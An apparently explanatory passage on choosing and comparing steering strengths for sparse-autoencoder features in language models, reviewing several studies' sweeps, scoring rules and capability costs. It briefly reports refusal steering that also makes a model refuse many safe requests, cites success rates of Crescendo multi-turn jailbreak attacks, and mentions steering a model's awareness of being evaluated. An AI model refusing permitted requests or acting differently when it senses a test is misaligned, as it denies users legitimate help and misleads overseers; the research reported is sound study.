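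The bound in the first step keeps the added vector from outweighing the model's own state. At layer 15 of Llama, it gives a grid from 0 to about 15. The spacing of the grid matters as much as the bound. The Eiffel Tower feature changes the model's behaviour sharply between strengths of about 7 and 9, so a grid of 0, 5, 10 and 15 would skip from almost no effect to badly damaged text. A coarse first pass can locate the change, and a second pass can test that range in steps of 0.5 or 1.

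Sampling many answers to one prompt averages out the randomness of sampling, but it can't show whether a strength that works on that prompt fails on other kinds. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, sampled 100 completions at a time, but all of them continued the words "I think" and ran to 33 tokens. Fifty prompts with one answer each would cover more situations, but differences between prompts couldn't be separated from random differences between samples. Sampling several answers to each of many prompts separates the two but takes more compute.

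Most of the model calls go to the judge. Louapre used a language model that rates each answer three times, so testing 50 prompts at 15 strengths would take 750 answers and 2,250 judge calls. Two measures that don't need a judge can narrow the grid first. One is the share of three-word sequences in an answer that are repeats. In short answers, a share above 0.2 usually means repetition is hurting the text, and across Louapre's sweep this share had a correlation of −0.9 with both fluency and instruction following. The other is surprise, the average of −log p per token when the unsteered model evaluates the steered text. Surprise is harder to interpret because it rises both when the model brings up the Eiffel Tower unprompted and when it writes nonsense. Neither measure can replace the concept score. The share of repeats had no correlation with it, and even counting the word "eiffel" had a correlation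 of only 0.45, partly because a model can refer to the tower without naming it.

### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Louapre, of the AI company Hugging Face, wanted to reproduce Golden Gate Claude, a public demonstration from May 2024 in which Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet towards the Golden Gate Bridge. He took his prompts from Alpaca Eval, a set of about 800 everyday instructions, and reserved half for choosing strengths and half for the final test. For each strength in the sweep, he generated answers of up to 256 tokens to 50 prompts. GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on the three criteria.

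Below a strength of 5, steering had almost no effect on the model's behavior. Between 5 and 10, the model began to mention the tower, but its fluency and instruction following fell abruptly. The threshold was about 7 to 9, roughly half the residual norm of 15. Above 10, the model mentioned the tower less often, and its output turned into patterns such as "E E E E E".

Louapre chose a strength of 8.5, where the average scores were about 0.75 for the concept, 1.5 for instruction following and 1.0 for fluency. His overall score for an answer was the harmonic mean of these three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. It averaged about 0.45 at this strength. On 400 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens, the overall score was almost the same, 0.44, but the concept score rose to 1.03, while instruction following fell to 1.35 and fluency to 0.78. Longer answers may explain these changes,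 since they leave more room both to mention the Eiffel Tower and to fall into a loop. An unsteered model whose system prompt told it always to refer to the tower scored 1.67 overall.

The steering worked unevenly, as the gap between the average ratings and the overall score shows. The harmonic mean of the three averages, 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78, is 1.0, more than twice the reported 0.44. Each criterion is rated 0, 1 or 2, so an answer's harmonic mean is 0 if any rating is 0 and at least 1 otherwise. An average of 0.44 therefore means that at most 44 percent of answers scored above zero, and that at least 56 percent failed completely on one or more criteria even at the "optimal" strength. Louapre's closing remark that steering fails on about 20 percent of prompts can't describe this first setting and presumably refers to his later, improved version.

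The same arithmetic limits how precisely 50 prompts can locate an optimum. Scores that are either zero or at least 1, with an average of 0.45, have a standard deviation of at least 0.5, so the average of 50 such scores has a standard error of at least 0.07. If the answers at two strengths are independent, their averages have to differ by about 0.2 to be statistically significant. A neighbouring strength with an average score of 0.3 could easily be as good as a strength of 8.5. Comparing the strengths prompt by prompt would help if some prompts are harder than others at every strength. Louapre calls the curve very noisy.

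He then lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.5, which favours likely tokens more strongly, and added a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. Together, these changes reduced repetition and improved fluency without lowering the concept score. The usable strength therefore depends on the sampling settings, and a sweep at one temperature may give the wrong strength for a model that runs at another. The changes also make the results harder to compare with other work, because some researchers leave out the penalty on the grounds that ordinary users don't set one.

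### Rules for choosing the strength

The harmonic mean comes from AxBench, a benchmark on which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for steering Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for detecting concepts in them. For ratings c (concept), i (instruction) and f (fluency), the score is

H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Using the arithmetic mean, the simplest alternative, can lead to choosing no steering at all. An unsteered model gets full marks for fluency and instruction following, so scoring zero for the concept lowers its total by only a third. The scores in this table are invented, and for simplicity H is calculated from the average scores instead of the scores for individual answers.

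| Strength | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Arithmetic mean | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.30 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The arithmetic mean is highest at strength 0 and the harmonic mean at 8. Choosing by the concept score alone gives 10, where the text is already poor. A fourth rule sets a minimum quality and picks the strength with the highest concept score that meets it. If instruction following and fluency must both score at least 1.5, this rule gives 6.

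The arithmetic mean also favoured little or no steering on Louapre's real scores. The harmonic mean avoids this problem but has other biases. Two of its three component scores measure text quality and tend to rise and fall together (their correlation was 0.8 in Louapre's sweep), so improving quality often raises the mean more than strengthening the concept does. When he tuned the strengths of eight Eiffel Tower features together to maximise the harmonic mean, fluency and instruction following improved, the concept score fell slightly, and the combined score was only marginally higher than with one feature. The harmonic mean also hides differences between prompts. A strength that gives perfect answers to half the prompts and gibberish to the rest averages 1.0, the same as one that gives a mediocre answer to every prompt.

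Soo and colleagues instead multiply two scores, one for the behaviour and one for coherence, each between 0 and 1. An unsteered model that shows none of the behaviour again scores zero. Coherence has as much weight as the behaviour, but the method doesn't separately check whether the model did what the user asked, and an open-ended prompt such as "I think" gives the model no task to fail.

On AxBench, steering with SAE features scored about 0.2 out of 2 and prompting about 0.9, according to Louapre's summary. Wu and colleagues chose the steering factor on five instructions and tested it on another five. Five instructions are very little data for choosing a strength when most answers score zero. If each answer had an independent 20 percent chance of scoring above zero, all five would score zero about a third of the time, and a good strength would then look no better than a useless one. Averaging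 over many concepts reduces the noise in the benchmark's final score, but badly chosen strengths still lower it.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) object to how AxBench sets the strength. They report that Wu and colleagues used one value for all features, although the benchmark's own description seems to describe choosing a value for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features in Gemma 2 9B to 20 values from 100 to 575 and generated 20 answers at each. They then split the answers into four parts, chose the best value on three and recorded its score on the fourth, and repeated this with ten different splits. This cross-validation uses every answer for both choosing and scoring strengths, but never scores a strength on the answers used to choose it.

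Their features came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a light form of finetuning, but did worse than prompting. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing the strength better, because they also chose and labelled the features with a new method based on tagged posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Their grid has no values between 0 and 100, so it would miss a feature that works best at a low clamp.

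A quality budget lets the user decide in advance how much damage is acceptable, but there may be no strength within the budget that steers the model well. At a strength of 8.5, the Eiffel Tower feature has a fluency of only 0.78 on the larger test, so requiring a fluency of 1.5 would mean lowering the strength towards the region where the tower hardly appears. That is still useful to know, since it suggests trying a different feature or a plain instruction.

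Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, set the strength without a judge. They steered two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B, towards strategies such as backtracking or checking a result by another method. For each feature and each validation sample, they started at a strength of 15, because higher values often caused repetition for most features. If the output repeated, they lowered the strength in steps of 1 until the repetition stopped. They then averaged the final strengths across samples and used that average for the feature on the test set.

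This search is quick, but the average it produces can be too strong for some samples. If three samples stop repeating at strengths of 7, 10 and 13, the average is 10, and the first sample would probably still repeat at that strength. Using a low percentile of the stopping points would prevent repetition in more samples but steer the rest more weakly. The search also can't find a strength above its starting value of 15, so a sample that could tolerate 20 still counts as 15.

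A larger limitation is that the rule brings every feature close to the point of repetition without checking how much the behaviour has changed, so it doesn't distinguish a strong feature from a weak one that breaks the text at the same point. Fang and colleagues measured the change afterwards by asking judges whether the steered text showed the strategy more than the unsteered text did. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the success rate in the Llama-based model was 88 percent for restating the problem but only 41 percent for reasoning from a hypothesis. The average over all strategies and both models was 76 percent, against 62 percent for vectors built from contrasting examples, so the rule can find strengths that work well.

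### Adding or clamping

Louapre repeated his test at 8.5 with clamping instead of adding. The model mentioned the Eiffel Tower more, and its fluency and instruction following did not get worse. But he reports that Wu and colleagues found clamping less effective than adding on Gemma. The two experiments used different models, SAEs and concepts, and Louapre tested only one feature, so neither result settles which method works better.

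He offers two explanations for the advantage of clamping but tests neither. Clamping may prevent excessive activations when the text already mentions the tower, since adding would raise an active feature by another 8.5. Or it may overcome "suppressor" features in the model that counteract the steering.

The way an SAE works makes the first explanation more plausible, provided that Louapre's clamp acts on the encoder's activation, as it does in Templeton and colleagues' method. Clamping and adding differ only on tokens where the feature is already active. For the Eiffel Tower feature, those are 0.007 percent of the reference text, so the two methods rarely differ until the prompt or the answer mentions the tower. On those tokens, clamping gives the smaller push. It never pushes harder than adding, because the encoder's output stays at zero however strongly the state points away from the feature.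 If a suppressor moved the state away from the feature, this kind of clamp would not compensate for it.

This reasoning also suggests that, for a rare feature on unrelated prompts, adding and clamping should have the same effect until the concept first appears in the answer. For a feature that is often active, adding can overshoot on many tokens, while clamping removes the feature's natural variation. Jørgensen and Hansen's results indicate that clamping can work well on Gemma, but they didn't compare it with adding. A sweep can include both methods, but this doubles the number of answers.

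### What a working strength costs elsewhere

A strength can pass all three of the judge's criteria and still damage abilities that the prompts don't test. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues measured such damage in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They clamped one feature after the sixth layer to make the model refuse dangerous requests more often. In preliminary tests, the output mostly began to change at clamp values above 10. They chose 10 as a balanced setting and 12 for uses where safety comes first.

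| Measure | Unsteered | Clamp 10 | Clamp 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe requests refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Success of multi-turn attacks (Crescendo) | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
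| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

In the table, increasing the strength from 10 to 12 raises refusals of unsafe Wild Guard requests by only 5 percentage points. It also raises refusals of safe requests by 28 points and lowers scores by 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K. The MMLU score of 36 percent is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four possible answers, and the steered model strongly preferred answer C. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so the model attempted the questions and got them wrong.

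Even the balanced setting lowers benchmark scores by more than some reasonable limits would allow. With a limit of 5 points per benchmark, it would pass on TruthfulQA, where the score drops by 4.9 points, but not on MMLU or GSM8K, where it drops by 10.2 and 12.5. Whether a strength counts as usable can therefore depend on the benchmark. A system prompt that asked the model to consider safety reduced the success rate of Crescendo attacks to 29.4 percent and left MMLU at 68.0. However, the prompted model refused 69.5 percent of Wild Guard's unsafe requests, fewer than with steering, and more than half of XSTest's safe ones.

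Steering with a feature unrelated to refusal, one for Western philosophy, caused even larger losses on some benchmarks. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, clamping a refusal feature to 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard requests from 59.8 to 80.0 percent and lowered the GSM8K score from 78.9 to 60.7. These are small models from 2024, and the Phi-3 experiments used a fairly small SAE with 24,576 features, so the losses may differ in size with larger models or finer features.

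Soo and colleagues measured the losses over a range of strengths in Gemma 2 2B. Their method, Feature Guided Activation Additions, builds a steering vector from several SAE features. It compares average feature activations on examples with and without the desired behaviour and keeps the features that differ most. It then uses a linear model of steering effects to find a vector that should produce those differences. They compared it with three other methods, including ordinary steering with one decoder direction, and scaled every vector to length 1 before adding it at layer 12.

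For all four methods, perplexity on web text (the exponential of cross-entropy, so lower is better) began to climb clearly at a strength of about 40, though the single decoder direction already did more damage than the others below that point. MMLU scores stayed close to normal up to about 50, fell steeply between 50 and 150, and ended near zero. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so at the highest strengths the model was probably no longer producing valid answers. The MMLU curves come from five questions in each of 57 subjects and vectors for only three behaviours. That is enough data to show the collapse, but too little to make small differences reliable, such as the slight gain at low strengths on a harder version of the test, which Soo and colleagues compare to the benefit of adding a little noise.

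These curves show that choosing a strength by its effect on short, open-ended text can miss a loss of capability. Soo and colleagues report 80 as the best strength for their "love" vector in the same model, well past the point where perplexity and MMLU scores begin to worsen. The completions at 80 are affectionate and mostly sensible, but a 33-token passage about love doesn't test factual recall or reasoning. If the steered model also has to answer questions, the sweep needs a capability test at every candidate strength.

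Weakening a feature may also lower accuracy. Fang and colleagues subtracted the direction of a feature associated with checking results by another method, and the Llama-based model then made such checks about 9 times per answer instead of 13. Its reasoning became 14 percent shorter, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 46.7 to 43.3 percent. That drop is equivalent to one of the competition's 30 problems, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

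### How a bad choice shows

Four kinds of failure call for different remedies, and a single overall score can't separate them.

| What goes wrong | How to recognise it | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | All scores, and the surprise of the text, stay near their unsteered values | A higher strength; if the text breaks before the concept appears, another feature |
| Repetition | The share of repeated three-word sequences passes about 0.2, and fluency collapses | A lower strength, a lower temperature or a repetition penalty |
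| Fluent but off-topic text | Fluency is high and repetition low, but instruction following or accuracy drops | A lower strength, and a test with questions that have known answers |
| Success on one prompt only | The average is moderate, but individual prompts score near the top or at zero | More prompts, and a rule based on the share of prompts that succeed |

Errors in fluent text are the easiest to miss. With the philosophy feature amplified, Phi-3 Mini claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, a comic that first appeared thirty years after his death. Neither a repetition check nor a fluency judge would catch this error.

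When results vary widely between prompts, there may be no single good strength. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (2025) criticises the usual practice of holding the strength constant throughout generation, because it can make the text unstable or repetitive. Louapre proposes steering only the prompt, only the answer, or at intervals. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using a classifier to decide which prompts to steer, so that the refusal feature isn't applied to safe requests. Each of these methods would add settings to the sweep.

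## Testing whether equal changes have equal effects

A sweep finds a strength for one feature. To learn whether that strength has as large an effect with another feature, a researcher has to test both under the same conditions. The researcher can either steer with both features at the same strength and compare the effects, or specify a change in behaviour in advance and compare α*, the smallest tested strength at which each feature produces that change.

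Two features can rank differently depending on whether we compare their effects at the same strength or the strengths they need to produce the same effect. Suppose feature A raises a model's refusal rate by 15 percentage points at a strength of 3 and never by more than 20, while feature B does nothing below 4 and raises the rate by 60 points at 8. A has the larger effect at 3, and B has the larger effect at 8. A needs less strength to produce a 10-point rise, but only B can produce a 30-point rise. Such reversals are likely when response curves have plateaus or S-shapes, so a comparison at one strength or one target effect doesn't describe the whole curve.

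Either comparison is fair only if the rest of the experiment stays the same:

| Keep the same | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Layer | The same push is a smaller fraction of the state in later layers, and fewer layers remain to act on it |
| Distance moved | Multiples of each feature's own maximum push some features further than others |
| Prompts and steered tokens | A strength that works on one prompt can fail on another |
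| Starting rate of the behaviour | One unit of log-odds takes a rate of 50 percent to 73, but a rate of 2 percent only to 5 |
| Outcome | A rise in refusals and a rise in mentions of a tower have no common scale |

The hardest part is measuring an outcome that can be compared across features, because features stand for different concepts. Researchers have scored several features on one behaviour, asked a judge whether steering with each feature produced its concept, or measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, regardless of direction.

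### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known comparison at fixed strength is Anthropic's 2024 study of steering factors in Claude 3 Sonnet. The team steered 29 features, which concerned social bias, political views and a few related subjects, at nine factors each. They tested the steered model on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. MMLU accuracy held up for all 29 features between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that range. The appendix by Durmus and colleagues describes the range for PubMedQA as "mostly shared".

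This is the strongest argument for using a single scale of strength for every feature. A user who kept every factor within 5 would have avoided serious damage to the model's general knowledge without running a separate sweep for each feature.

The team then stayed within that range and asked Sonnet multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. The table shows how its answers changed as the factor rose from −5 to 5.

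| Feature | Answers measured | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion | +50 |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion | −47 |
| Political neutrality | Anti-abortion | +18 |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-immigration | about −25 |
| Discrimination awareness | Anti-immigration | −25 |
| Political neutrality | Anti-immigration | +24 |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration | +21.6 |
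| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration | 3.9 (direction not stated) |

Steering with the pro-life feature changed the immigration answers more than five times as much as steering with the feature about immigration did. On BBQ, a test of social bias, raising the steering factor for the gender bias awareness feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent, although the feature doesn't necessarily fire on text about age.

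The smaller of the two immigration figures may be sampling noise, because Anthropic estimated each answer rate from ten samples per question and warns that this made the curves fluctuate, especially around a factor of zero. Comparing only the endpoints also misses any changes between them. The left-wing feature lowered the rate of anti-immigration answers from 25 percent to almost zero. Since a rate can't fall below zero, the feature might have lowered it by more if it had started higher.

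### How a shared range and unequal effects can both hold

The knowledge tests and the opinion questions measure different things. Steering can be too weak to make Sonnet forget facts and still be strong enough to change which of two opinions it chooses. Suppose the model answers factual questions correctly 95 percent of the time, and steering shifts the log-odds of a correct answer by one unit, upwards on half the questions and downwards on the other half. Average accuracy falls only to about 93 percent. On an opinion question, an upward shift of one unit would raise the rate of one answer from 50 to 73 percent. A feature whose direction is unrelated to that opinion could lower accuracy by the same two points without changing the opinion.

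So the shared range means that none of the 29 features had crossed the threshold where damage starts. We can infer little from it about how much effect each feature had below that threshold. The threshold may also vary more between features than it appears to. Nine evenly spaced factors between −20 and 20 would be 5 apart, so a feature that starts to do damage at 6 would look the same as one that starts at 9.

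The factors are probably multiples of each feature's maximum activation. If so, equal factors moved Sonnet's state by different distances, and Anthropic doesn't report the maxima of these features. If the effect grew in proportion to distance, the whole gap would be explained by the pro-life feature having a maximum 5.5 times as large as the immigration feature's. The study is therefore good evidence that equal factors have unequal effects, but weaker evidence that equal distances do.

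The labels may mislead too. The "immigration" feature fires on the idea of foreigners taking jobs from native workers, which is only one argument in the immigration debate. Anthropic chose its features by the text they fire on, and a feature's effect on the model's output may not match that text.

Prompting Sonnet with views on abortion also changes its answers on immigration, as steering does. When Durmus and colleagues told it in the prompt to hold views that generally favour abortion rights, it chose the anti-immigration answer 16 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent when the views were generally opposed to abortion. Opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration seem to be linked in Sonnet, so a push towards one would also bring some of the other. The pattern isn't consistent, though, since a prompt *strongly* in favour of abortion rights gave 41 percent.

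A feature may also fail to produce the intended effect within the safe range. The post *selectively reducing eval awareness and murder in gemma 3* describes steering Gemma 3 27B with features for evaluation awareness (the model's recognition that it is being tested) and with one for murder. The murder feature caused many more broken responses than the others, and no strength tested brought murder rates close enough to zero without significant breakdown. This is one feature in one model, but it shows that the Sonnet result isn't a general rule.

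### Random features at a strength of 5

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) chose features at random, which gives a better idea of what a typical feature does than Anthropic's selection by topic. They steered at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a research model with only 70 million parameters. All decoder directions had length 1, so a strength of 5 moved the state by the same distance for every feature.

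The test used 300 of the SAE's 16,384 live features. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and each feature was steered on three prompts. GPT-5.1 then compared how the steered and unsteered texts related to the explained concept, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 meant no difference. A rating of 4 or more counted as a success.

Only 57 of the 900 steered texts (6.3 percent) succeeded. Each of the 300 features steered three texts, so between 19 and 57 features (6 to 19 percent) worked at least once.

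Pushing the same distance clearly had far more effect along some features than along others. But the failures don't show that the remaining features have no effect. Some may need a larger push, some may have a wrong explanation, and a model this small may be unable to write about some concepts at all. The successes are also uncertain, because the model sampled its text at a temperature of 0.7 and two unsteered texts would also differ. Jedryszek and Crook don't report how often the judge would rate such a pair at 4 or above. They chose a fixed strength after trying several ways to set it. Scaling the push to the size of the residual stream gave better average ratings but often fewer clear successes.

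Jedryszek and Crook also trained an SAE with a penalty on large weights. Its success rate was 13.0 percent (72 of 555 texts), about double the earlier 6.3 percent, but this covers only the 185 of 300 sampled features that received a valid explanation. If the other 115 counted as failures, the rate would be 8.0 percent, and 900 texts are too few to distinguish that from 6.3 percent. The penalty also left only 1,699 live features, and they attribute the better result mostly to this pruning of weak or redundant features.

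### Pushes of equal length in other directions

Any vector will change a model's output when added to its activations if it is long enough. To show that a feature's direction matters, an experiment also needs to test adding vectors of the same length in other directions, and the choice of those directions can determine the result.

An early test of this kind appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Jack Lindsey took a four-layer model with an SAE after the third layer, set active features to zero or doubled them, and measured how much the model's loss rose. He compared this with the effect of other changes of the same size. He notes that a random vector is a weak comparison, because a model's states vary much more in some directions than in others and SAE features probably lie mostly in the important ones, so he added a stronger baseline. He concluded that models respond to feature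 directions significantly more than chance would predict, but called the result preliminary. His figures average over features, so they can't show how much the effect differs from one feature to another.

Lee and Heimersheim showed how much the baseline matters. They added vectors of equal length to the state before layer 6 of GPT-2 small, at each of about two million tokens of web text. The lengths ran from 0 to 101, and two real states at that layer are on average 82 apart. They measured the effect with the KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities move from their original values and is zero if nothing changes. For each piece of text, they picked a random live feature that was not active in it.

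On average, features from every SAE tested changed the output more than random directions did. A harder baseline used directions that share the natural variation of the model's states, each computed as the difference between two artificial states with the same covariance as real ones. Whether features changed the output more than these directions did depended on the SAE.

A calculation shows why the harder baseline has more effect. GPT-2 small's state has 768 dimensions, so a random vector of length 40 typically has a component of about 40/√768 = 1.4 along any one direction. Suppose one direction accounts for 10 percent of the states' natural variance. A vector of the same length that follows that variance typically has a component of 40 × √0.1 = 12.6 along that direction, about nine times as large. If the later layers rely on that direction, they receive a much larger signal.

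Features from sparser SAEs, which use fewer features per token, had larger effects at the same length. Among SAEs of similar sparsity, the plain "end-to-end" type's features had the smallest effects, even though end-to-end SAEs learn to preserve the model's output instead of only its internal state. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that this type's feature directions are spread more evenly through the space, like random ones. The right steering strength for a feature therefore depends on how the SAE was trained as well as on the model.

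They also found a flaw in earlier comparisons. A push from the current state towards another one contains the negative of the current state, so it partly erases what the model has already computed. Such pushes had larger effects than pushes of the same length without that component. The distance between the start and the target can also distort comparisons. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, this distance varied between perturbations, which directly influenced where along the path the output changed abruptly.

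*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested much larger pushes. It used function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. These aren't SAE features, but SAE work needs the same kind of controls. A Qwen model had to turn verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English into Spanish. The prompts contained examples with shuffled answers, which hid the task, and the researchers measured how far steering restored the model's preference for the right answer. A score of 1 means that steering increased this preference as much as copying in the states of a correct prompt at all remaining layers.

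In Llama, the task's own vector scored 0.824, and four other directions of the same length scored between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the task's own vector scored 0.544, a random direction 0.175, and three structured directions 0.612 to 0.665. Two of the three came from the same task, so their success is not very surprising. But the third was the function vector of a different task, and it did at least as well as the task's own vector. Someone who tested only the task's own vector in Qwen, or compared it only with a random direction, would have concluded that its direction was specific to the task.

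The vector was 26 times as long as the natural difference between the states of correct and shuffled prompts in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. At the natural length, it scored only 0.017 in Llama and 0.007 in Qwen. Shih and colleagues also picked one task and layer per model where steering worked well, so the contrast between Llama and Qwen may not extend to other tasks.

### The strength needed to raise refusals by 10 points

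Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, used the other design and held the effect fixed. They steered one feature at a time and counted how many of 100 unsafe requests the model refused. With B(α, f) as the refusal rate when feature f has strength α, the required strength is

α*(f) = min { α : B(α, f) − B(0) ≥ 0.10 }

The tested strengths were 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. If a feature never raised refusals by 10 percentage points, its α* counts as censored, meaning that it lies above 20.

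To select features, they ranked all features in the SAE by how much more often each fires on unsafe prompts than on neutral text, and kept the top 300. Then they clamped each of these and dropped those that hardly changed the next-token probabilities. This left between 75 and 300 features for each model and layer. They adapted the filter from Arad and colleagues, who reported that steering worked two to three times as well after removing features with low output scores. The adapted version is looser because it accepts a change in the probability of any tokens, not just those the decoder direction points to.

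Another filter removed broken answers. It discarded an answer if it had fewer than five tokens, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or was very improbable under the unsteered model (an average log-probability below −5 per token). At layer 20, this filter removed about 24 percent of the answers.

In Gemma 2 2B at layer 20, 88 of the 100 features reached the target. The required strength was 2 for 23 features, 3 for 39, 5 for 25 and 10 for one. Even among features chosen for the same behaviour, the required strength varied fivefold, and 12 features never reached the target. Still, 87 of the 100 reached it by a strength of 5, which is a fairly narrow spread given that each feature could have needed its own scale.

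The grid can exaggerate small differences. A feature with an α* of 3 has its real threshold between 2 and 3, and one with an α* of 5 has its real threshold between 3 and 5, so the two thresholds could be 2.9 and 3.1.

### Crowded features need less

Khan and colleagues tried to predict α* without steering, using two measures of how crowded a feature's decoder direction is. Maximum cosine similarity is the direction's similarity to the closest other direction in the SAE (1 means identical, 0 means at right angles). Neighbour density is the direction's average similarity to its 50 closest neighbours.

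The table gives rank correlations between these measures and α* for the features that reached the target. A correlation of −1 would mean that, of any two features, the more crowded one needed less strength.

| Model and layer | Features | Censored | Mean α* | Neighbour density | Maximum similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 100 | 12 | 3.39 | −0.288 | −0.299 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20, larger SAE | 100 | 11 | 3.39 | −0.435 | −0.404 |
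| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 100 | 27 | 3.84 | −0.512 | −0.425 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 75 | 2 | 4.25 | −0.546 | −0.490 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 100 | 46 | 4.83 | −0.327 | −0.409 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 300 | 0 | 6.11 | −0.188 | −0.266 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 300 | 0 | 6.71 | −0.220 | −0.163 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | 113 | 15 | – | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |

At layer 24 of the 2B model, where steering often destroyed the text, the correlations were weak enough to be chance.

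In Gemma, the correlation is moderate, at −0.546 across 73 features, and its 95 percent interval of about −0.69 to −0.36 excludes zero. Khan and colleagues suggest that the signal is stronger in the larger model, but layer 20 is about halfway through the 9B model and three quarters of the way through the 2B one, so size isn't the only difference. In Llama, crowding explains at most 7 percent of the variation in rank.

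The ranking can't be used to set a steering strength. When Khan and colleagues used the geometry measures, together with a measure of which features fire together, to predict log α* for features left out of the fit, the R² was between −0.005 and 0.068 at layers 20 and 22 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model. An R² of 0 is no better than always guessing the average. At layer 36 of the 9B model it was −0.698, much worse than guessing the average. Khan and colleagues attribute the poor predictions to the coarse grid, but grouping features into a few ordered values blurs the ranking too, and the ranking still held. A nonlinear relationship, or a few features with extreme values, might better explain the gap between ranking and prediction.

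The predictor was somewhat better at separating easy features (α* of 3 or less) from hard ones (higher α*). Given one of each, it put them in the right order between 61 and 82 percent of the time in the Gemma models, while chance would give 50 percent.

These figures leave out the censored features, the ones that never reached the target, which users would most like to avoid. If isolated features are harder to steer with, the censored features should be the most isolated, and including them should keep the correlation strong. At layer 22 of the 2B model, including them weakened the correlation with density from −0.512 to −0.222. Khan and colleagues point out that ties between censored features reduce correlations, but a drop this large suggests that many of the 27 censored features weren't isolated.

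In Qwen, the censored features were the more crowded ones, and the correlation over all 113 features was positive (0.275). Khan and colleagues describe this as geometry predicting whether a feature can be steered at all. The direction is the opposite of Gemma's, so someone who applied the Gemma rule to Qwen would favour the features most likely to fail. They attribute the result to how the Qwen SAE was trained, though the Llama SAE is the same type and shows a weak relationship in the usual direction.

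In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with vectors made from contrasting prompts. Another simple predictor, the separation between the positive and negative examples, also failed: it barely correlated with steering success (−0.045). Average scores for the behaviour ranged from 91 out of 100 for personality traits to 51 for imitating public figures. Bas and Novak don't report giving the vectors equal length, so differences in length may explain part of that range.

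### Whether neighbours do the work

Khan and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call co-recruitment. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of c, adding α along one also moves the state by αc along the other. Steering with a feature that has many refusal-promoting neighbours would therefore add their effects to its own, whereas steering with an isolated feature would produce only that feature's effect.

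Results from the larger SAE count against this explanation. That SAE has four times as many features, and its average neighbour density is 0.323 instead of 0.194. If crowding itself reduced the strength needed for steering, the larger SAE's features should need less, but the mean α* was 3.39 for both SAEs. Khan and colleagues take this to mean that relative crowding matters, but the mechanism they propose depends on the actual similarities. Steering also adds only one vector to the model's state, and adding more features to the SAE can't change what that vector does. Crowding may only indicate which regions of the state space the model uses heavily.

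The paper's direct evidence for co-recruitment is that the neighbours of easy features lie closer to a "refusal direction". The average similarity was 0.129 for easy features and 0.038 for hard ones, and the correlation with α* was −0.450. However, the refusal direction is the average of the selected features' decoder directions, and this definition partly produces the result. An average is pulled towards the directions where most of its members lie, so neighbours of features in a dense group will be close to it whatever the group represents.

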